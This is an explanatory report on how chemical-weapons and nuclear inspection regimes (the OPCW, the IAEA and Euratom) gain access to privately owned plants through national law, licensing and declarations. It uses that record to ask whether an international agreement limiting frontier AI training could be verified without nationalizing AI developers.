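# How chemical weapons and nuclear inspections cover private industry, and what that shows about verifying AI companies

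## The question and the two inspection systems

In arms control, verification means checking whether a party keeps an agreement. Inspectors do this using declarations (formal reports of sites, materials and activities), measurements and visits. They have worked inside commercial plants for decades under two international systems. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies what it calls safeguards to nuclear material.

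Their record bears on how inspectors could verify an agreement among several states to limit the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The organizations that train these models, called frontier AI developers, are mostly private companies, and one country may have several. Would each state first have to combine its developers into one government project, or could inspectors check the companies as they are?

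Supporters of a single project argue that it would give a government direct control over all frontier AI development on its territory and give inspectors one counterpart to deal with. They believe rival companies are too numerous and too loosely tied to the state for a treaty to bind them.

The chemical and nuclear systems provide a test of part of that claim, as long as three conditions are kept separate. Private ownership concerns who holds the shares in a plant. State consent concerns whether the government has agreed to let inspectors in and continues to do so. Technical verifiability concerns whether the plant contains anything inspectors could measure that would reveal a breach. A government can keep inspectors out of a plant it owns or let them into a private one. Nationalization here means state ownership or direct state operation of AI development, so licensing, auditing or inspecting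 a company does not count.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Its members, called States Parties, must never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or use chemical weapons, or transfer them to anyone. They must also destroy the weapons they have, and destroy or convert the factories that made them. The OPCW has 193 member states, according to Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness*. As of September 2025, Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had not joined, though Israel had signed the Convention without ratifying it. The same ban binds every member, including the great powers. The United States was the last declared possessor to finish destroying its stockpile, which the OPCW confirmed in July 2023. The declared stockpiles of all states totaled 72,304 tons.

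Those stockpiles belonged to governments, but the treaty also covers private industry because many chemicals used in weapons have ordinary uses too. *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), an OPCW background paper for a United Nations conference, gives the criteria for the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 holds toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, most of them developed or used as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals can be used to produce weapons but have certain legitimate uses, and industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals have significant legitimate uses, and industry makes them in bulk. The treaty also applies to other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), which make unlisted organic chemicals above set tonnages and could perhaps switch to weapons-related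 ones.

In industry, the OPCW checks that the state's declarations are accurate and that the plants serve only purposes the Convention allows. It does nearly all of this through routine inspections, which are planned visits to declared sites and imply no suspicion. The Convention also provides a much stronger instrument, the challenge inspection, which any State Party can demand at short notice on the territory of any other. The inspected state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop the inspection. As of the OPCW's 2025 paper, no state had requested one.

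### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and forbids them to pass nuclear weapons to anyone else. Every other member promises not to make or acquire such weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards under Article III.

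The IAEA is older than the treaty. Its Statute, which took effect in 1957, lists safeguards after tasks such as supplying materials for peaceful nuclear work, exchanging information and training scientists. The nuclear inspectorate is therefore part of a body that also promotes the industry it inspects.

What it may check depends on the kind of agreement a state has signed:

- A comprehensive safeguards agreement puts all of a state's nuclear material in peaceful use under safeguards. This is the standard form for states without nuclear weapons.
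- An Additional Protocol, which most of those states have added, gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, some of which hold no nuclear material.
- Under a voluntary offer agreement, one of the five nuclear-weapon states lists civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses some of them to safeguard.
- India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that cover only specific items.

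Under each type of agreement, inspectors check whether the state has moved nuclear material from peaceful work into weapons. An Additional Protocol also lets them search more thoroughly for material the state never declared. The third type, the voluntary offer agreement, matters a good deal for AI because it covers the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. These include the United States and China, where most frontier developers have their headquarters. The NPT requires Japan and Germany to open their civilian nuclear industries to inspectors, but it does not require this of the United States or China.

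By the end of August 2025, the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 States Parties, up from the 3,000 that Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported ten years earlier. In 2025 alone, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to its annual summary of findings, the Safeguards Statement for 2025, as reported in El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives 191 states for the same year, and Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, gives 192.

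### From declaration to referral

The two inspectorates follow much the same sequence, which begins with a declaration. A chemical company reports to its country's National Authority, the government office that collects such reports and submits declarations to the OPCW. A nuclear operator reports to a state or regional authority, which reports to the IAEA.

Small quantities protocols show how much depends on this step. States with little or no nuclear material can sign one to simplify their duties. The original 1974 text suspended the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the IAEA's right to verify anything there. In 2005, the IAEA's board decided that this was a weakness in the system and approved a stricter text. The agency now draws no conclusion for states that keep the old text, and 11 still did at the end of 2025.

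Inspectors then choose where to go. The OPCW picks from the plants that states have declared. The IAEA uses a more elaborate method, described in its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). For each state, a group of IAEA staff considers how that state could obtain material for a weapon, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. The group then estimates how long each route would take. To keep these estimates consistent across countries, experts from member states helped define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing one significant quantity of nuclear material. A significant quantity is roughly the amount that could be enough for a first bomb.

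A route that would take two years or less counts as near term, one of two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. Short routes get the most attention, especially those that pass through separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium, or the enrichment and reprocessing plants that can produce them. The group sets a detection target for each step on a route, then decides which measures will meet the targets and how often and how intensively inspectors should apply them.

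The IAEA bases its level of effort on the state's technical capabilities in the nuclear fuel cycle, the agreement the state has signed, and the kind of conclusion the IAEA has so far been able to draw about it. Who owns the plants is not a factor. This is some evidence that an inspectorate can plan its work around what a country is able to do, without much regard to how the country has organized its industry. But the evidence comes from favourable cases: by mid-2025 the IAEA had applied the revised method to 45 states, all with an Additional Protocol and a clean overall record, and had not yet assessed how it would work in the nuclear-weapon states.

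OPCW inspectors then visit the plant to compare it with its declaration and look for any sign of Schedule 1 production. They can give less notice when the chemicals are more dangerous. India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention (2024) lists the minimum notice it receives as 24 hours for a Schedule 1 facility, 48 hours for Schedule 2, and 120 hours for Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs.

Nuclear inspectors monitor sites with equipment they leave in place, as well as by visiting. In 2025, according to Xinhua, the IAEA kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running, verified more than 24,000 seals, took nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. It can also carry out a complementary access, which is a visit under the Additional Protocol to check for undeclared activity or settle a question. It gives 24 hours' notice of these visits, and sometimes as little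 as two. They made up only 183 of 3,011 field verifications in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

Staff at headquarters then evaluate what the inspectors found. The OPCW can send samples to a network of outside laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to remain members. The IAEA reaches a conclusion about each state every year, and the wording depends on how much it could check. Of the 138 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2025, it concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, it concluded this only for declared material, because it had not finished evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. For the five nuclear-weapon states, the conclusion covers only material in selected facilities. The IAEA's conclusion for 2024 was that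 this material either stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements".

In the last, political step, inspectors report any problem they cannot resolve to a body of governments. At the OPCW, this is first the Executive Council. At the IAEA, it is the Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries and meets five times a year, according to CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts*. Serious cases can then go to the United Nations Security Council.

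Iran is the current example. In June 2026 the IAEA's Director General sent *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) to the Board and the Security Council in parallel. By then, inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to enriched uranium that Iran had declared, some of it highly enriched. A later Board document, IAEA (2026), repeats the Director General's finding that this was a matter of compliance with Iran's agreement. A speech published by the European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), makes the same point and notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities. Inspectors know how to measure enriched uranium and had measured this uranium before, but they no longer had Iran's consent.

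Inspection failed differently in Syria, where inspectors had formal consent and a declaration, but the declaration was false. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of declared chemical agents. In January 2016 the OPCW verified that everything Syria had declared was gone, but it could never establish that the declaration was complete. The OPCW went on to document repeated use of chemical weapons in the country, in some instances by the Syrian armed forces.

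Both programmes had a single state owner, but that did not make either of them verifiable. Two hard cases cannot show, however, that private ownership would have been any easier. The problem is different in Ukraine, where the government cooperates but conditions outside its control prevent the IAEA from verifying some of the material it has declared. A state's consent does little to help inspectors at a site the state does not control.

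### Who owns the inspected plants

Most of the chemical plants that the OPCW inspects are commercial, largely because the treaty covers Schedule 3 chemicals and the products of OCPFs, which are ordinary goods that companies make in volume for sale. Some Schedule 1 sites are exceptions, such as government laboratories that make small amounts of an agent to test protective equipment. Industry inspections make up nearly six in ten of all the inspections the OPCW carried out between 1997 and August 2025. The other 3,518 were connected with chemical weapons themselves.

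States control some commercial chemical plants. Stock-market investors own BASF in Germany and Dow in the United States, but the Chinese state controls Sinopec, one of the world's largest chemical producers. The OPCW's industry total includes both kinds of plant, so the 4,891 inspections are good evidence of access to commercial production but weaker evidence of access to private property.

Ownership of nuclear operators is more mixed. Constellation Energy, which runs the largest reactor fleet in the United States, is investor-owned, as are Kansai Electric Power in Japan and Iberdrola, which owns the Cofrentes reactor in Spain. The Japanese and Spanish companies are better examples because their countries have comprehensive agreements, which put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The IAEA inspects an American reactor only if the United States has listed it as eligible and the agency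 has picked it.

Other nuclear operators are state companies. The French state has owned all of EDF since 2023, the Swedish state owns Vattenfall, and Russia runs its reactors through the state corporation Rosatom.

Some companies have both state and private owners. In 2025 the Finnish state held just over half of Fortum, which operates the Loviisa reactors, and private investors held most of the rest. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power belongs to KEPCO, a listed company in which the South Korean state and its development bank together held about 51 per cent. Urenco, which enriches uranium, belonged in equal thirds to the British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE.

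Urenco, which enriches uranium, is probably the most informative of these companies for the AI question. Enrichment is one of the processes for which the IAEA sets its highest detection goals, because the machines that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. Urenco has plants in the Netherlands and Germany, which both have comprehensive agreements, and inspectors work at these plants even though private shareholders own part of the company.

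## How a treaty between states binds a private company

Only states can join the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a company such as Urenco is not a party to either. If a company in Hamburg makes a chemical it should not, the OPCW takes the matter up with the German government, and the company answers to German law. International inspectors therefore depend on national law for access to a private company's site.

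Article VII of the Convention, reproduced in full on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each State Party to prohibit people and companies ("natural and legal persons") on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state itself to do. The state must back this prohibition with criminal law that also covers what its citizens do abroad. It must also set up a National Authority and tell the OPCW what laws it has passed.

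Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to implement the treaty and leaves the method to the state's "constitutional processes". Britain and the United States took on the same duty but gave their companies rather different rights.

### From Article VII to a British factory gate

An English plant that makes several hundred tonnes a year of an unlisted organic chemical counts as an OCPF. The duties of the private company that runs it come from the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, which Parliament passed a year before the Convention took effect. Anyone who develops, produces, possesses, transfers or uses a chemical weapon faces up to life in prison. The offence covers acts abroad by British nationals and by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, although Article VII of the Convention requires this only for individuals.

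Few commercial firms will ever come near that offence. The parts of the Act that affect them concern information and entry.

The government first needs to know that the plant exists, so the law makes companies identify themselves. *The Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996* originally gave an operator until 15 January to notify the government if its site had made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The minister can then serve a notice requiring the company to provide any information the Convention calls for, and can order it to keep records. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a company that ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse can be fined, and anyone who knowingly gives a false answer can be imprisoned for up to two years.

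The information goes to the UK National Authority, an office in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. According to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the office contacts about 350 organizations a year, including companies, universities and government bodies. The national declaration it compiled for 2024 went to the OPCW on 18 March 2025, within the Convention's 90-day limit.

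If the OPCW then selects the English plant for a routine inspection, the National Authority warns the company. It can also send someone to explain the process to managers, according to *An Inspector Calls!* (2001), a British government guide for companies. The minister can issue an authorization that names the inspectors, the type of inspection and the area they may enter. The authorization gives the inspectors the same rights in British law that the Convention gives them internationally.

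The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* allows inspections without a judge's involvement. The occupier can ask to see the authorization, but until the inspection is over, they cannot go to court to stop or delay it. If the government's escort asks for help, a police officer may use reasonable force. Anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors, or refuses an escort's request without a reasonable excuse, commits an offence and faces a fine. The government may refund what the inspection costs the company.

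Ireland has the same treaty duty but restricts force more. Its *Chemical Weapons Act, 1997* lets officers force entry only with a warrant.

Since 1997, Britain has received about 150 inspections at sites that handle Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unlisted organic chemicals. It received five inspections in 2025, three at plants making unlisted organic chemicals and two at the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down. The ministry reports that none left an unresolved issue. The Act puts the same basic duties on a publicly traded company, a family firm and a university, and the government does not need to own a chemical plant to get inspectors into it.

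### States that have not passed full legislation

Many governments have not completed this chain. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) measures national laws against seven "initial measures", the minimum for a state that has no declarable chemical plants. They include controls on scheduled chemicals, penalties, and criminal law that applies abroad. At the end of July 2025, 130 of the 193 States Parties had laws covering all seven, 36 had laws covering some, and 27 had none or had not reported any to the OPCW. About a third of the members therefore had no full legislation on record 28 years after the Convention took effect.

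The figures come from states' own reports, and only nine of the 27 replied to the OPCW's latest request. All but one of the 193 states have named a National Authority, but such an office can do little more than ask companies to cooperate unless a law backs it. Many of the 63 probably have little chemical industry, but some states with declarable plants have yet to report the further measures those plants require.

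### Consent and warrants in the United States

The United States had been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention for about three years when inspectors first visited its commercial chemical plants in 2000. It ratified the Convention before it took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. The Commerce Department did not publish rules for companies until 30 December 1999, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006).

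The State Department is the American National Authority, while the Commerce Department deals with the companies. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security leads, hosts and escorts inspections of declared facilities, according to its *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*.

American law differs most from British law when a company refuses an inspection. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court has applied it to business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court ruled that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a workplace whose owner had refused them. But for routine checks it accepted an administrative warrant, which is easier to get. The government can show that it chose the site under a reasonable general plan, and needs no evidence that the owner has broken the law. This suits the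 OPCW's routine inspections, which imply no suspicion.

Congress built the 1998 act around this distinction. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which the company may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If the company refuses, the government can apply for an administrative warrant, normally without the company present. It must swear, among other things, that the plant is subject to routine inspection and that the OPCW selected it under the Convention's procedures. If the sworn statement covers everything the law requires, the judge must promptly issue the warrant.

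A company can therefore delay a routine inspection but would find it hard to prevent one. Willfully refusing entry for an authorized inspection is unlawful. The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, posted on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, originally set the civil penalty at up to $25,000 per violation, with each day counted separately. That is a small sum for a large chemical company, and the warrant probably puts more pressure on it, because resisting a warrant means defying a judge.

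A challenge inspection is much harder to impose on an unwilling American company. The government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning real grounds to believe that a crime has occurred or is occurring. Another country's suspicions might not be enough. The Convention allows a state to take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to settle the concern in some other way. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no American judge has had to apply the probable-cause test to one.

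### The limits Congress set

Some of the limits in the 1998 act repeat the Convention's own. For example, a judge can issue a warrant to inspect a Schedule 3 plant or an OCPF only if the visit would not bring the country's total inspections of such plants above 20 that year. The Convention never allows more than 20 of these inspections a year in one country.

Other provisions seem intended to reassure companies. Under the U.S. Code, an agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation accompanies each inspection team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not. Congress presumably wanted companies to know that an arms-control visit would not turn into a pollution inspection. A separate section of the Code lets a company sue the government for compensation if an inspector's actions amount to taking its property.

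Inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the Convention requires it. This rule hardly limits them at a chemical plant, where they can check most of what they need to from production records and samples. A similar rule would be a serious obstacle at an AI developer, because the records of its training runs are largely research data.

Two of the limits weaken verification more directly:

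- **Samples.** No sample taken in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. The OPCW's system of outside laboratories depends on being able to send samples to more than one country, so that no government has to trust another's analysis. In a dispute over an American plant, every laboratory available to the OPCW would be on American soil. The British guide, by contrast, tells companies that samples may leave the site for laboratories chosen by the OPCW.
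- **National security.** The President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the country if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception. If a President used this power to block an inspection that the Convention requires, the United States would be in breach of the treaty, even though the refusal was lawful at home.

The President's power covers government laboratories as well as private factories, so nationalizing a plant would not remove it. The obstacle is state consent, which a government can qualify in its own statutes after ratifying a treaty.

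### What *Bond v. United States* decided

In the best-known court case about the 1998 act, federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, under the act's ban on using chemical weapons. After learning that her husband had fathered a child with her friend, Bond spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The case did not involve a company or an inspection.

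In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices agreed to overturn Bond's conviction. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the federal ban on chemical weapons did not cover an ordinary local assault. American states normally prosecute such crimes, and he found no clear sign that Congress had meant to take over that role. Because this narrow reading settled the case, the majority did not decide whether Congress can use a treaty to reach matters that the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have ruled against the government on constitutional grounds.

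The decision did not change the act's rules on reporting and inspection. It is also weak evidence that the Constitution would prevent a treaty from covering AI companies. They do business across the country, so Congress could probably regulate them under its power over interstate commerce. A company that objected to inspectors would have a better argument under the Fourth Amendment.

### Nuclear operators and their licences

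The United States uses licensing to bind nuclear companies to its inspection agreements. A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency for civilian nuclear safety and security, to run a commercial reactor or fuel plant. The NRC's rules in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 75) turn the country's agreements with the IAEA into duties for these companies. If the IAEA selects a plant from the list the United States has offered, the operator must provide information about the plant's design, keep accounts of its nuclear material, file reports and admit inspectors. The US government passes the reports to the IAEA.

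The NRC can fine an operator that does not comply, or suspend or revoke the licence it needs to run the plant. A manufacturer of ordinary chemicals that defies the Commerce Department may have to pay a penalty, but it does not need a Commerce licence to stay in business.

Licensing works less well for the places without nuclear material that the Additional Protocol opens to the IAEA, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts, because many of them have no NRC licence to lose. When Congress passed a law to carry out the Protocol in 2006, it reused its approach to chemical inspections. The government seeks the owner's consent and, if the owner refuses, applies for an administrative warrant.

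### Euratom's direct dealings with companies

In the European Union, an international body deals with nuclear companies directly. Six countries founded the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, by a treaty signed in 1957, and all 27 EU states now belong to it. Its safeguards inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Commission regulations bind nuclear operators without needing a national statute. Urenco's plants in Germany and the Netherlands send their material accounts to the Commission, which reports to the IAEA. Commission and IAEA inspectors often inspect together.

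Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty gives the Commission's inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to check nuclear material. If someone resists an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the EU's Court of Justice for an order. In an urgent case, it can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards.

The Commission can also punish a company directly. Under Article 83 it can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, put the company under outside administration for up to four months, or take away its nuclear material. In 1990 it placed ANF, a fuel manufacturer in Lingen, Germany, under administration for breaking the safeguards rules, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1993. Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA has comparable power over a company.

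Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty also makes special fissile material, which includes plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community. Article 87 gives companies that lawfully hold this material an unlimited right to use and consume it, as long as they meet their treaty obligations. A private utility can therefore buy enriched fuel, burn it in its reactor and sell the electricity without ever formally owning the fuel.

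The rule requires public ownership of only the nuclear material. Private investors can still own the company and its plants, and they keep the profits. A supporter of nationalization could cite the rule as a case where governments insisted on public ownership of something dangerous, but inspection does not seem to require it. The inspectors' rights of entry come from the treaty's chapter on safeguards, which is separate from the chapter on ownership, and the IAEA inspects private nuclear plants in Japan without owning any of the material there.

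Euratom has direct authority over companies, but it too depends on the consent of states. Its safeguards exclude material that a member state has set aside for defence, an exclusion that matters mainly in France. After the United Kingdom left Euratom in 2020, the Commission's inspectors lost their general right of entry to British plants, and a British regulator took over their work at the end of that year.

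### Why the chemical industry helped to design the Convention

Governments negotiated the Convention in Geneva through the 1980s and early 1990s, and chemical companies took an active part. The main trade associations in the United States, Europe and Japan sent experts to consult with the negotiators. In 1989 Australia hosted a conference in Canberra that brought industry representatives together with officials from more than 60 countries.

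Companies also opened their plants for trial inspections. A government team acted as the future inspectorate at a working plant and used its records, equipment and samples to try to establish what it was making. Managers watched for anything that might reveal a commercial process. The trials helped negotiators find out how much access inspectors needed and how much companies could tolerate.

Some features of the final system suit industry. Routine inspections of Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs last no more than 24 hours unless the company agrees to an extension, and companies can protect sensitive information through managed access. It is hard to tell which of these features industry won and which governments would have chosen anyway, since governments also had secrets to protect.

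The companies had practical reasons to help. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, particularly after news that Western firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme. They also expected governments to tighten export controls, and many preferred a single set of international rules to a growing number of national ones.

Trade mattered even more once the text was final. The Convention bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals between members and non-members from April 2000 onward. While the US debated ratification, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, warned that staying out could cost its member companies up to $600 million a year in export sales. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

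Chemical companies helped to build an inspection system that covers their own plants, but they did so on favourable terms. The Convention banned chemical weapons, which they did not sell, and protected their trade in other chemicals. An agreement to limit AI training would restrict the main business of the companies it covered, so their support would probably be harder to win. A trade rule, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to non-members, might still give developers good reason to want their governments in the agreement.

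Industries do not always respond as the chemical companies did. In the 1990s, governments began negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none. American drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants, mainly because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, citing the risk to confidential business information among its reasons.

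## What chemical companies declare and how plants are chosen for inspection

A company's duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on which chemicals it handles and how much of them, whoever owns it.

According to the OPCW's 2024 annual report (OPCW, 2025), 80 States Parties had 5,502 plants and laboratories to declare at the end of that year. Of these, 5,072 handled enough material to be subject to inspection. The OPCW inspects about 200 a year, so most sites go a long time without a visit, and how it chooses sites matters a great deal.

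### The chemicals the Convention covers

Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin and also saxitoxin, a poison that collects in shellfish and that laboratories use in tiny amounts for medical and diagnostic work. States must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical to another member, but the Convention waives the 30-day period for 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin sent for such work. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

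Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, in inks and dyes, but it can also be made into mustard gas. Phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, was one of the main poison gases of the First World War. The plastics industry now makes it in very large amounts to produce polyurethane foam and polycarbonate.

The OCPF category is much broader. It covers plants that make "discrete organic chemicals", which include nearly every carbon compound with a definite structure, such as aspirin. These plants matter because their equipment is versatile, according to UK government guidance for companies (2016). Compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine have a lower declaration threshold, since nerve agents and mustard gas contain these elements. Many ordinary insecticides also contain them. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt, so most oil refineries are too.

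### Thresholds for declaration and inspection

The Convention's Verification Annex sets one threshold for declaring a site and, in most cases, a higher one for inspecting it. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces the rules for Schedule 2 (*Verification Annex Part VII*), Schedule 3 (*Verification Annex Part VIII*) and other chemical production facilities, or OCPFs (*Verification Annex Part IX*). The Schedule 1 rules are in Part VI, which the OPCW publishes with its text of the treaty.

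| Category | A state must declare a site that handles | The OPCW can inspect a site that handles | Minimum notice | Maximum duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | More than 100 g a year for research or medicine; any amount at the state's main small-scale facility or its facility for protective work | Any declared amount | 24 hours | No fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 | More than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | More than 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours |
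| Schedule 3 | More than 30 tonnes of one chemical | More than 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| OCPF | More than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes in total, or 200 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Part VI gives no notice period for Schedule 1, so the 24-hour figure in the table comes from India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. For the other categories, the inspectors and the inspected state can agree to extend a visit.

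Schedule 2 has three pairs of thresholds because some of its chemicals are much more dangerous than others. The lowest pair applies to BZ, a drug that armies once developed to incapacitate soldiers. The middle pair applies to the other toxic chemicals on the list, and the highest to precursors such as thiodiglycol. An ink maker that uses five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year falls between the two thresholds in the highest pair, so it has to declare its site but will not receive a routine inspection.

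Companies that produce or use Schedule 2 chemicals have to declare their sites, but for Schedule 3 chemicals only producers do. A factory that buys phosgene, a Schedule 3 chemical, and turns all of it into plastic would not have to declare its site under Schedule 3.

A company cannot avoid the Schedule 2 threshold by dividing production among buildings on the same site. UK government guidance (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that expect to make 20, 25 and 15 kilograms of a chemical with a threshold of 100 kilograms. The company must add these amounts together, and it has nothing to declare only because the total, 60 kilograms, is below the threshold. But the threshold applies to each site separately, so a company could stay under it by spreading production over several sites. A threshold for AI training would have the same weakness if a developer could split a training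 run between data centres.

A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to be declared to the OPCW, although 100 grams of a nerve agent could kill many people. National law can cover some of these laboratories. In 2025 the United Kingdom declared one Schedule 1 facility, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero issued licences for Schedule 1 chemicals to 11 organizations in medicine, pharmaceuticals and research, two of which could produce them.

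### What a declaration contains

An ink company that uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year has to report the site's name, owner and address, the building where it uses the chemical, and the plant's main activities. It must also report how much thiodiglycol the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year, what it used the chemical for, and how much it expects to use next year and when.

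The company that makes phosgene reports its production only as a range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. An aspirin manufacturer reports even less. It gives the site's name, owner, address and main activities, the approximate number of plants, and a range for total output, but it does not have to list the chemicals it makes. Inspectors may therefore know little about an OCPF's products before they arrive.

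States send their figures for each year within 90 days of the year's end. For Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites, they also send a forecast at least 60 days before the year begins, and must report any extra activity at least five days before it starts. States send no forecast for OCPFs, so a new plant that starts making an unlisted chemical in January 2025 does not have to appear on its country's list until the end of March 2026.

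Many states miss these deadlines. According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 72 States Parties had declared their 2025 activities by 31 March 2026. They included China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The year before, 76 met the deadline and a total of 101 eventually declared. Kuwait's declaration for 2024, which covered Schedule 2 sites and OCPFs, arrived on 30 March 2026, a year late.

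The OPCW can check some of this information by comparing trade figures, because the exporting and importing states both report the same shipment. For 2023, States Parties declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the threshold, and the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of them, or 70 per cent. Most of these probably come from differences in customs codes, dates and rounding, but a suspicious shipment would be hard to notice among so many mismatches.

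Mistakes in declarations also waste inspections. In 2024 inspectors went to three OCPFs and found that the sites were not inspectable at all.

### Choosing by risk and choosing at random

The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 sites mainly by risk. A site above the inspection threshold must receive a first visit within a year of declaring its activity. During that visit, inspectors assess how toxic the chemicals and the final products are, how much of the chemicals and their ingredients the site stores, how much it can produce, and how easily someone could convert it to make or fill weapons. The OPCW uses their assessment to help decide how often to return. It must also time its visits so that the company cannot predict them, and it cannot carry out more than two routine inspections of a site each year.

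The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs for inspection at random, usually with a computer program, using weights that make some sites more likely to be picked. One weight spreads inspections fairly across the world's regions. Another reflects what the OPCW knows about a site, such as its characteristics and activities. For OCPFs, the Convention added a third weight based on proposals from governments, but left governments to agree later on how these proposals would work.

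Many sites are both Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs. If inspectors have already visited a site as a Schedule 3 plant, the OPCW treats it as previously inspected when it draws OCPFs, which lowers its chance of a second visit.

None of these factors depends on whether the state or private investors own the site. Risk-based and random selection lead to very different inspection rates. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 States Parties in 2025. The table compares these inspections with the number of sites open to inspection at the end of 2024.

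| Category | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2025 | Years to visit every site once at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 49 | 5 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| OCPF | 4,441 | 130 | 34 |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 25 |

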